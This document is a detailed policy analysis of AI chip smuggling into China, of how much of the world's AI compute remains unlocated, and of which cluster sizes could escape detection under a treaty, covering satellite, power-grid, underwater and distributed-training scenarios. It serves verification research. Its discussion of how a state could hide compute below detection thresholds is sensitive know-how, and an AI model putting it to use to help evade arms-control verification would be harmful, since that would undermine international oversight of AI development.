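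Three months is quick for this field, but the chips had already arrived. Apart from the hold on Supermicro's shipments, the two Malaysian seizures are the only entries in the table where investigators are known to have stopped the goods in transit. The other methods trace chips through records of completed sales. Parties to an agreement that relied on these methods would often learn of a violation only after the violator had its chips, although the violator would still need time to install a large cluster.

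The reporters could work quickly because the chips were sold on an open market. Sellers in China needed customers and had no legal reason to hide from them, so journalists could find the sellers too. Epoch AI notes that smuggling is harder for journalists to uncover when the end user arranges the imports itself. A government buying chips for an undeclared cluster could do this and would not need to advertise.

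## How many chips have been smuggled, and how reliable are the estimates?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips in China. Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate in April 2026, which put their combined computing power at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity but roughly a third of China's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That could be true of Nvidia's sales even if the chips matter a lot to China.

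Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts with chips that allegedly left the lawful supply chain, and the other starts with sellers in China. Both are Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each uncertain input and record the spread of results.

### From allegations to a total

Epoch AI listed 12 alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The 12 cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed's missing chips for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total.

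The model then discounts these claims. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then cuts the remaining total by about 20% to account for inaccurate reporting. Using the middle of each range gives roughly 150,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's published medians imply about 130,000.

The last step is to divide the 130,000 H100e of evidence by the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing capacity that authorities or journalists have found. Epoch AI's median rate of 24.5% gives 530,000 H100e, the median for this half of the model, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the detection rate if the evidence stays at 130,000 H100e.

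| Assumed detection rate | Estimated total (H100e) | Still undetected (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160,000 | 30,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 | 90,000 |
| 33% | 390,000 | 260,000 |
| 24.5% | 530,000 | 400,000 |
| 10% | 1.3 million | 1.2 million |

### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI could not measure what share of chip smuggling is detected, so it based its estimate partly on evidence that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling, partly because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments that nobody stopped. The Supermicro indictment, for example, covers more than a year of alleged sales.

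But tax authorities can audit randomly chosen returns to learn how much evasion they normally miss, and nobody has done the equivalent for exported chips. American export enforcement also has few staff. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) report that a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The agency responsible, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had $55 million for enforcement in 2024. This suggests the true rate could be well below 25%.

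The detection rate may be higher because large schemes are hard to hide. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, the undetected chips would equal almost three more schemes the size of the Supermicro case, or many small ones.

Epoch AI gives the 90% range for the rate as 10–80% in the main text of its report but 10–60% in a footnote. The footnote probably describes the model better, because its range matches the median it gives, 24.5%, if the distribution is lognormal, a common choice for such inputs. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is 24.5% for 10–60% and 28% for 10–80%. The discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

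Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. This wording is stronger than its own model supports, since the model puts the chance of a lower total at slightly more than 5%.

### Counting sellers and their sales

The other half of the model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, a range it took from Grunewald and Fist. It assumes 20 to 200 in 2025, when there was less reporting on the number of sellers.

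It also follows Grunewald and Fist in assuming that a seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. This range affects the estimate far more than the number of sellers does. Seventy-five sellers would move about 15,000 chips a year at the low end and 900,000 at the high end.

Grunewald and Fist calculated from press reports that the average seller handled about 200 chips a year, the bottom of their range. They allowed for much higher sales because reporters also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. A few big sellers could well dominate the market, but in that case most of the estimated volume comes from sales that nobody has documented.

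The strongest evidence of big sellers is the *Financial Times* investigation of the months when the United States restricted the H20. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, used dozens of sales contracts, company filings and interviews to identify at least $1 billion of sales in three months. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. One seller reportedly accounted for almost $400 million, so Epoch AI allowed for sellers moving chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year during that period. The documented sales are 9% of the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in all of 2025.

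Some buyers import chips without going through these sellers, so Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle 82% of the trade and scales up its result accordingly. This half of the model has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual GPUs. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per GPU listing. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be around 100,000 GPUs. But only one platform gave stock figures, some listings were probably fake, and large buyers tend to negotiate directly. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

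Semafor's *Nvidia repair work reveals China smuggling* (2025) cites a Reuters report that about a dozen Chinese companies repair Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export to China. A sizeable number of these chips are therefore probably in use there, although China bought some of the older models legally before the restrictions.

### Combining the two halves

Epoch AI combines the halves by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on the alleged diversions. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the 700,000 from the seller calculation because both halves occasionally produce very high values, which pull up the average. For example, if one half gives 530,000 and the other gives 2 million, their equally weighted average is almost 1.3 million.

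Averaging also narrows the interval. The top of the combined range is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with about 9 and 10 times for the separate halves. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two halves are largely independent. But five smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some servers in the *Financial Times* report may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

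### Why agreement with other estimates is weak confirmation

Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025 and reached 452,000 H100e in total. The next table uses Epoch AI's comparison, whose figures differ slightly because Epoch ran the CNAS model itself. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
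|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The chip counts are fairly close. The gap in computing capacity is wider, at about 54% in both years, because Epoch AI counts more chips and assumes they are newer models. It estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

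However, the three estimates share much of their evidence and some of their assumptions. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 unchanged and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI also took its numbers for sales per seller from CNAS, and the researchers who made the two earlier estimates commented on its report. An error in the CNAS assumptions about sellers would therefore affect all three totals. Epoch AI's calculation from alleged diversions is more independent, but it depends on the assumed detection rate.

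ChinaTalk also made a mistake in borrowing the CNAS estimate. It counted all 140,000 chips as equal to an H100, but CNAS assumed that about a third were older, slower A100s. Correcting this would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e. A single case, the Supermicro indictment, had a bigger effect, leading ChinaTalk to raise its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Epoch AI's database of who owns the world's AI chips is not an independent check either, because Epoch AI added its own smuggling estimates to it on 30 April 2026, the day after publishing them.

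### What forecasters expected in 2023

In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird guessed in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of restricted chips that year. They forecast 5,500 for 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000, and gave a roughly 20% chance of more than 25,000. The forecast assumed that people linked to China would attempt large-scale smuggling and that the United States would not add countermeasures.

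Later that month, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) predicted smuggling of thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year under similar conditions. Grunewald and Fist later described this prediction as a 50% chance of more than 12,500 smuggled chips in 2024.

The forecasters were right that smuggling would grow, but their central figures were much too low. If the *Financial Times* report is right, sales reached $1 billion in three months, more than four times the IAPS forecast for all of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year, 280,000 chips, is about 50 times the IAPS forecast and above the top of the forecast's 95% interval. For 2024, the three large orders reported in the press total 9,200 chips, so the true total very probably exceeded 12,500.

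Part of the error came from policy changes after the IAPS forecast. The tighter export rules of October 2023 and the H20 restriction of April 2025 gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

Grunewald and Aird had a better sense of how the trade might grow. They thought a few companies posing as cloud providers could divert far more chips than many small shell companies. Their central estimates for 2025 were 14,000 chips through the fake cloud providers and 1,500 through the shell companies. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations also involve a few very large purchases, though on a much greater scale than Grunewald and Aird expected.

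### New evidence since April 2026

Later evidence about Megaspeed is mixed. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) reports that Nvidia visited more warehouses and now says it has identified "substantially" all of the missing chips. But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. It also said it had visited eight data center operators, two of which denied having Megaspeed's servers. If none of the chips went to China, the median for the diversion half of Epoch AI's model would fall from 530,000 to about 380,000 H100e.

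A smaller problem is that Epoch AI may have counted about 8,000 chips twice, if the more than 1,000 servers that the December indictment links to Megaspeed held eight chips each.

Other claims imply a much higher total. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive, whom prosecutors have not charged, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments. Chinese companies allegedly used these shipments to move about 240,000 banned chips into China. If the mix of models was the same as in the Supermicro case, those chips would equal about 420,000 H100e, almost two thirds of Epoch AI's median estimate for the entire trade.

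The report relied on two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how much of the $7.5 billion overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. But Megaspeed's known imports were worth only $4.6 billion, and Leong (2026) says in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* that the difference points to other intermediaries.

In November, SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gave an even larger figure. It estimated that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, based on the firm's model of where every AI chip goes. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted this into a chip count by assuming about a kilowatt per chip.

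Applying Epoch AI's power formula to 1.5 GW gives 0.9 to 1.8 million H100e, depending on whether the chips are H100s or B200s and whether the 1.5 GW is facility power or IT power. This range could be consistent with Epoch AI's own estimate, which stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, Epoch AI's median would have reached about 1.1 million H100e by mid-November 2026. The SemiAnalysis model tracks chips from the factory, so it could be a valuable independent check, but the firm sells the model and outsiders cannot examine its full method.

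The $3.2 billion Malaysian trade gap that Juniewicz found is compatible with any of these totals. It would represent about 180,000 H100e if it consisted entirely of smuggled servers like those in the Supermicro case.

### What would narrow the range?

Trials and audits could establish how many chips Supermicro's and Megaspeed's customers diverted. This would improve the part of the estimate that is based on evidence, 130,000 H100e, but the total would still depend on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

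Researchers could estimate the detection rate directly by tracing a representative sample of chips on sale in China. If a quarter of the sample came from schemes already on Epoch AI's list, the detection rate would be about 25%. The *Financial Times* report covers some of the same months as the Supermicro indictment, so the serial numbers of the servers it describes would be a useful place to start.

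Random inspections would avoid the need for a detection rate. CNAS proposed in 2023 that the US government keep a registry of exported chips and check a random sample. If 10,000 out of a million chips were missing, 229 random checks would have a 10% chance (0.99^229) of finding every chip in place. A clean result would therefore give 90% confidence that fewer than 10,000 were missing.

Inspectors could also use a larger sample to estimate what share of chips is missing. If 50 out of 1,000 sampled chips were missing, the 90% interval for the share of all registered chips that are missing would be about 4–6%, far narrower than the range of any current smuggling estimate. CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year. Inspectors would need a complete registry and a way to recognise replicas, and they would still have to find out which missing chips had gone to China.

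Customs data may help sooner. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a tool that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chip imports. Analysts could compare those imports with the power available in each country's data centers. Grunewald gives the example of a Bangkok company in the Supermicro case that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 MW of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred MW.

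## How much AI computing power has not been located?

Smuggled chips are only a small part of the AI computing power that outside analysts cannot locate. In December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, leaving more than half at unknown locations. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary, uncatalogued data centers, but the figures are too rough to rule out a large hidden cluster.

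### Counting chips from sales figures

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates most of the total from sales revenue. Nvidia, the largest seller, reported about $264 billion of revenue from AI computing products between February 2022 and October 2025. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia told investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price based on press and analyst reports to estimate how many were sold.

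The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. That would buy 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

Jensen Huang provided a rare check by disclosing how many chips Nvidia had shipped outside China through October 2025. In the last row of the table, each Blackwell GPU counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e).

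| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

Huang said 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each one separately. Epoch AI did not resolve the difference, but it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper, slower Blackwell versions than Epoch AI assumed, which would make the gap in computing capacity smaller than the table suggests.

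A 7% error is good for outsiders working from financial reports, but it amounts to about 860,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's entire New Carlisle site.

Estimates for other manufacturers have less support. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of Google chips by dividing Google's estimated payments to its supplier Broadcom by a chip price based on production costs. It relies mainly on a company disclosure for Amazon's chips and on outside analysts for Huawei's. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span roughly a factor of two, and Epoch AI is least confident in the Amazon figures.

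### From 15% to 46%

Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the capacity operating at the sites in its database with the capacity of all chips sold, allowing about three months for installation. At the end of March 2026, it had located 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold through 2025, or 26%.

| Date | Sites in the database | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
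| 31 March 2026 | – | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The first figure, roughly 15%, was the share of the computing capacity delivered worldwide that Epoch AI had found. TechSpot mistakenly reported it as the share held by obscure, undiscovered facilities.

Coverage tripled in 13 months but rose by only two percentage points after September, even though Epoch AI added 13 sites. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, analysts have to locate 2.6 times as much each year to keep coverage constant.

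The amount of unlocated AI computing power has probably not shrunk. In March it was 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). By December the database included 15.7 GW of IT power, or about 15.7 million H100e using the rule of thumb of 1,000 H100e per megawatt. If that is 46% of the total, the world has about 34 million H100e, of which roughly 18 million are unlocated.

### Why the range is so wide

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the December figure is 30% to 79%. If the located capacity is 15.7 million H100e, the unlocated capacity could be from about 4 million to 37 million H100e.

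Independent errors in the estimates for individual sites would explain little of this. For most sites, Epoch AI expects its estimate of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value 80% of the time. If 99 equally large sites had unrelated errors, overestimates and underestimates would mostly cancel, and the total would be within about 5% of the truth nine times out of ten. But some errors are shared, because Epoch AI uses the same allowance for networking and other IT equipment everywhere and infers most sites' chip types from the same ownership database. If that allowance is wrong, many of the estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

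Uncertainty about the world total matters more than uncertainty in the site estimates. A typical entry in the sales database is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way. If the world total is equally uncertain, coverage could be anywhere from 31% to 69%, even with perfect site estimates.

Timing also complicates the estimate, because manufacturers record a sale when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the chips may then take weeks or months to reach a data center and start running. Broadcom shipped Google chips totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Including or excluding those chips would change the December coverage figure by about three percentage points.

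The sales database also omits smaller chip manufacturers, which makes coverage look too high. It still counts chips that owners have retired, which makes coverage look too low, but Epoch AI thinks this effect is small because most AI chips are new.

### Who owns the unlocated chips?

Ownership data give the best evidence that most of the unlocated capacity is ordinary. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100e. Even if they owned all 5.2 million H100e located by March, another 9.1 million of theirs would remain unlocated. At least 60% of the unlocated capacity therefore belonged to these five American companies, which publish accounts and mostly rent out their computing power or use it in their own products.

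Smaller cloud companies probably own much of the remainder. The largest, CoreWeave, had an estimated 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation. Epoch AI also lists Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Sales to those projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025.

Epoch AI has not looked for most of these chips, because it prioritizes the largest sites. It acknowledges that data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Its coverage has risen largely through methods it was already using, which also suggests that the remaining gap is due to a lack of research.

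None of this rules out hidden chips. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100e would have been less than 1% of the unlocated capacity in March, so nobody could have noticed it in the total.

### A ceiling on hidden chips

Much less computing power is unaccounted for when researchers look for its owners instead of its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten noted in July 2026 that Epoch AI had attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million units to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million had Chinese owners and 3.36 million had other owners. They expect that researchers could trace much of the rest too, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat a million as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, because it can't contain more chips than are missing.

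These units are called chips, but Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million is in H100 equivalents (H100e). A million H100e is about 395,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 1.3 million of Huawei's 910Cs, so reading the million-chip ceiling as a million B200s would overstate it by a factor of 2.5.

Even in the right units, the ceiling of one million H100e is high, at about the capacity of Stargate Abilene. It also depends on a judgement about how many more owners researchers could identify. Without that judgement, the arithmetic supports a ceiling of 4.5 million, and elsewhere in the paper Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of chips without a known owner at "hundreds of thousands to millions".

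Epoch AI assigns chips to companies by estimating each company's share of Nvidia's revenue, not by tracing the chips to data centers. Nvidia says its largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For example, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft.

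Verification requires knowing where chips are as well as who owns them. The one million figure appears to leave out most of the 1.12 million H100e with Chinese owners, which are the chips an American inspector would worry about most. If the Chinese government wanted an undeclared cluster, it could use chips that foreign analysts had counted as Chinese-owned but never located.

Small accounting errors are also large compared with the clusters an agreement might ban, as the next table shows.

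| Error or uncertainty | Size (H100e) | Equivalent number of 100,000-H100e clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the 20.2 million total | 202,000 | 2 |
| Gap between Epoch AI's Nvidia model and Huang's figures | 860,000 | 9 |
| Oracle chips counted twice | About 1 million | 10 |
| Width of the 90% interval for smuggled chips | 1.3 million | 13 |

Until 15 April 2026, Epoch AI did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for other owners, which inflated both that category and the world total. This bookkeeping error was as large as the proposed ceiling on hidden chips.

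A much smaller error could also matter. The data published with Epoch AI's March coverage estimate include a test entry with the same values as Google's Omaha site, which was 65,000 H100e at the time. It is unclear whether the 5.2 million total includes this duplicate, but the duplicate is 13 times the size of a 5,000-chip cluster.

Sales accounting can therefore show roughly how much computing capacity exists and which companies own most of it, but not whether a cluster of 100,000 H100e is missing. A missing cluster of that size becomes harder to detect as the total grows, since a 1% error in a total of 34 million H100e is 340,000 H100e.

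### Following chips from the factory

An agreement could replace these estimates with a count that doesn't depend on prices or revenue. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries declare their existing chips and let inspectors check them, while new chips are added to a register at the factory. Security cameras or location-reporting features on the chips would show whether the chips stayed where their owners said they were.

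Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach to searching for buildings partly because small sites are hard to find. Twenty clusters of 5,000 H100s could share a banned training run that would otherwise need one cluster of 100,000, and each small cluster would need only about 6 MW. They think a determined government would pay for this even if splitting the work raised costs by 30%.

Most data centers have nothing to do with AI. In 2024, non-AI computing accounted for more than 80% of data center power use. A rule requiring states to declare every medium-sized data center would cover hundreds or thousands of irrelevant sites, including some that run classified government networks. Chips are closer than data centers to what the agreement would regulate.

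The AI chip supply chain also has few enough producers to monitor. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the necessary lithography machines.

The main weakness of chip tracking is that a register started today would follow new chips from the factory but depend on owners to declare the tens of millions already sold. If total computing capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year, those older chips would make up 38% of it after one year and 15% after two. But an agreement to limit AI might slow chip production, and the older chips would then remain a large share for much longer. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. Inspectors would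 need to search for undeclared sites most intensively at the start, when the register was least complete.

Smuggling would create new gaps, so inspectors would have to keep checking chips after every resale. Following chips only to their first buyer is not enough, as the 50,000 missing from the count at Megaspeed showed. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that there is no particular cluster size at which tracking would fail, although smaller numbers of chips are easier to acquire illicitly.

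Chips made inside the monitored state are harder to account for. Outsiders can check Nvidia's sales against its audited revenue, but they have no such check for Huawei. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory that makes frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to keep secret. But a state would not need a secret factory if it could underreport the output of a known one. They propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track, but do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other had done so.

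Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction. A register could show that 50,000 chips were missing, but inspectors would still have to find them. If a state kept inspectors out of its chip factories, other governments would have to rely much more on finding the data centers where it used the chips.

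## At what size does a cluster stop being detectable?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most AI data centers down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is hiding them. If someone is, outsiders can't completely rule out even a site of 100,000 H100e, though one that large would be difficult to conceal.

### What gives a data center away

The outdoor cooling equipment that analysts look for in satellite images becomes more ordinary as clusters get smaller. The table mostly follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who allow about one kilowatt per H100e. They give no power figure for 100,000 H100e, so that row uses the ratios at Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger campus. The last column applies their percentages to the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, a total taken from Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026).

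| Cluster size (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 85–210 MW | Large banks of cooling towers or chillers | Not estimated |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | About 180,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | About 2.5 million |

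At 100,000 H100e, the power use alone is unusual. Parshall finds only about 50 American industrial sites that average 150 MW or more, all in heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. But 3% of several million buildings is still well over 100,000, so an analyst would have to notice that the towers were too large or too numerous for the building. Electricity records would not be enough to identify the cluster either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much power day and night.

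A cluster of 1,000 H100e uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Sharper pictures from aircraft would not help much at that size, because there is no distinctive feature to see.

Several proposed agreements would regulate clusters far smaller than satellite images can reveal. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would require states to register any cluster above 16 H100e. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits in operations per second. If these are 16-bit operations, one proposal would regulate clusters above about 100 H100s and ban those above 10,000, while the other would regulate clusters above 1,000 and ban those above 100,000. Satellite images might help enforce the bans, but not the lower limits.

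The 10,000 figure also depends on how efficient the chips are. With 10 MW of IT power, a site would have about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's ratio and almost 12,000 at Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's projection for the last building at Google's Omaha site, due in 2028, implies about 50,000 for the same power. If analysts can only find sites above 10 MW, the amount of computing they can miss at a single site will grow as chips become more efficient.

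### The test behind the 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten rely heavily on one test of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. Joshua Clymer published the classifier in 2025. It recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results are consistent with a detection limit anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence of how often the classifier fails on small sites, because a classifier that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e but can't establish the smallest detectable size. More effort or an intelligence agency's resources might lower that size.

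The limit could also be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the classifier recognised. If there were only ten, the true success rate could be as low as 74% even with a perfect score. Parshall also gives 10 MW as the limit for satellites, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten for it, so the figure is not independent evidence.

### How false alarms swamp a national search

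Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. In a national search, that number could matter more than the share of data centers it recognised.

Suppose a country has 5.9 million commercial buildings, like the United States, and 20 of them contain hidden clusters. A classifier that finds all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would also produce 59,000 false alarms, or about 2,950 for each real one. Buying a sharp image of every flagged building at $1,000 each would cost $59 million, and an analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 10,000 hours. To keep false alarms from outnumbering real ones, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one building in 300,000.

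Combining two kinds of evidence would greatly reduce false alarms. If electricity records also wrongly flagged 1% of buildings, and the two sets of errors were unrelated, only about 590 buildings would be wrongly flagged by both. But the errors would probably be related, because a large hospital, for example, has big chillers and also uses a lot of electricity at night.

### Underground and underwater sites

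A state might build a cluster on the seabed, where satellites can't see the computers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 MW and about 75 to 100 sealed capsules, far more than anything built underwater so far. Microsoft's two-year experiment off Orkney, in Scotland, used 240 kW.

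Other states would find it hard to detect such a cluster once it was running. Satellites can't see capsules 30 metres down, and in most open coastal waters the heat would disperse too much to stand out at the surface. A listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to pick up the hum of the electrical equipment, which would probably mean placing it in the other country's territorial waters. Ships and offshore wind farms hum at the same frequency.

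Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables a large site would need. Other states could track those ships and watch the shipyards that could build the capsules.

Repairs to an underwater cluster would create further chances of detection. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption about every half hour. Spare equipment could cover for some failures, but Teague and colleagues expect that ships would have to return often enough for others to notice. They consider underwater sites a much harder way to evade a treaty than underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings.

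They say much less about underground sites than underwater ones, only that staff could maintain them more easily and that they may be easier to detect once built. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, seismic sensors can detect vibrations from underground machinery. The sensors must be near the suspected site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

### Why the size that matters is shrinking

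A state that wanted to train a banned model might not need a large cluster, because a smaller one can do the same work more slowly. A training run of 10^26 operations, the level above which a California law regulates developers, is about 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. On Parshall's assumptions, 100,000 H100s would finish it in about two weeks, and 2,000 would finish it in about two years. The 2,000 chips would draw 3.3 MW including cooling, which is below the 10 MW limit.

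The chips might not have to be in one place either. Developers normally train a large model on closely connected chips because the chips exchange results after every step. In newer "distributed training" methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before the sites combine their changes. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), this could in theory work over connections slower than 100 megabits per second, about the speed of home internet. Modern data centers use connections at least 4,000 times as fast.

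Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated training across sites of at most 16 H100e, which MIRI's draft treaty would not require to be registered. Completing 10^26 operations within about two years took 4,706 sites, with hardware costing $3.8 billion in total. The resulting model would be only as good as one trained in a single data center with about a fifth as much computation. Parshall used a modified version of the simulator, with faster connections and looser memory limits, and found that only 131 sites were needed.

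The largest published training run of this kind used less than 1% as much computation, and the simulator's efficiency estimates come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact numbers very uncertain above 10^26 operations.

The general finding is already a problem for treaty negotiators. As the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or monitoring of known sites does. Rahman recommends chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers and limits on the memory of unregistered hardware, and thinks that monitoring internet traffic would probably not work. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that combining methods makes it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret.

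### Looking for small clusters on the electricity grid

Parshall proposes looking for the electricity that small sites use. Two Nvidia servers, each with eight H100s, together draw about 16 kW in practice, and cooling adds roughly 60%, for a total of about 26 kW around the clock. An American household averages 1.2 kW. Parshall thinks a home is a very unlikely location, because the installation would use as much power as 20 households and would probably need its own air conditioner all year.

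About 943,000 American commercial buildings, or 16%, average more than 25 kW, so a business that used 26 kW would not stand out for that reason alone. Constant use is much rarer, since most businesses close at night and their average use is only about half their peak. Parshall looked for buildings whose average was more than 90% of their peak in a typical month. Only 6 of 796 buildings in a set of real meter readings met this test, as did about 8 of 492,000 in a national computer model.

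If the real readings are representative, about 3,700 of the 492,000 buildings would cause false alarms, which is few enough for inspectors to visit. However, both figures cover only buildings that use at least 50 kW on average, about twice as much as a 16-chip installation, and constant power use may be more or less common among buildings that use less.

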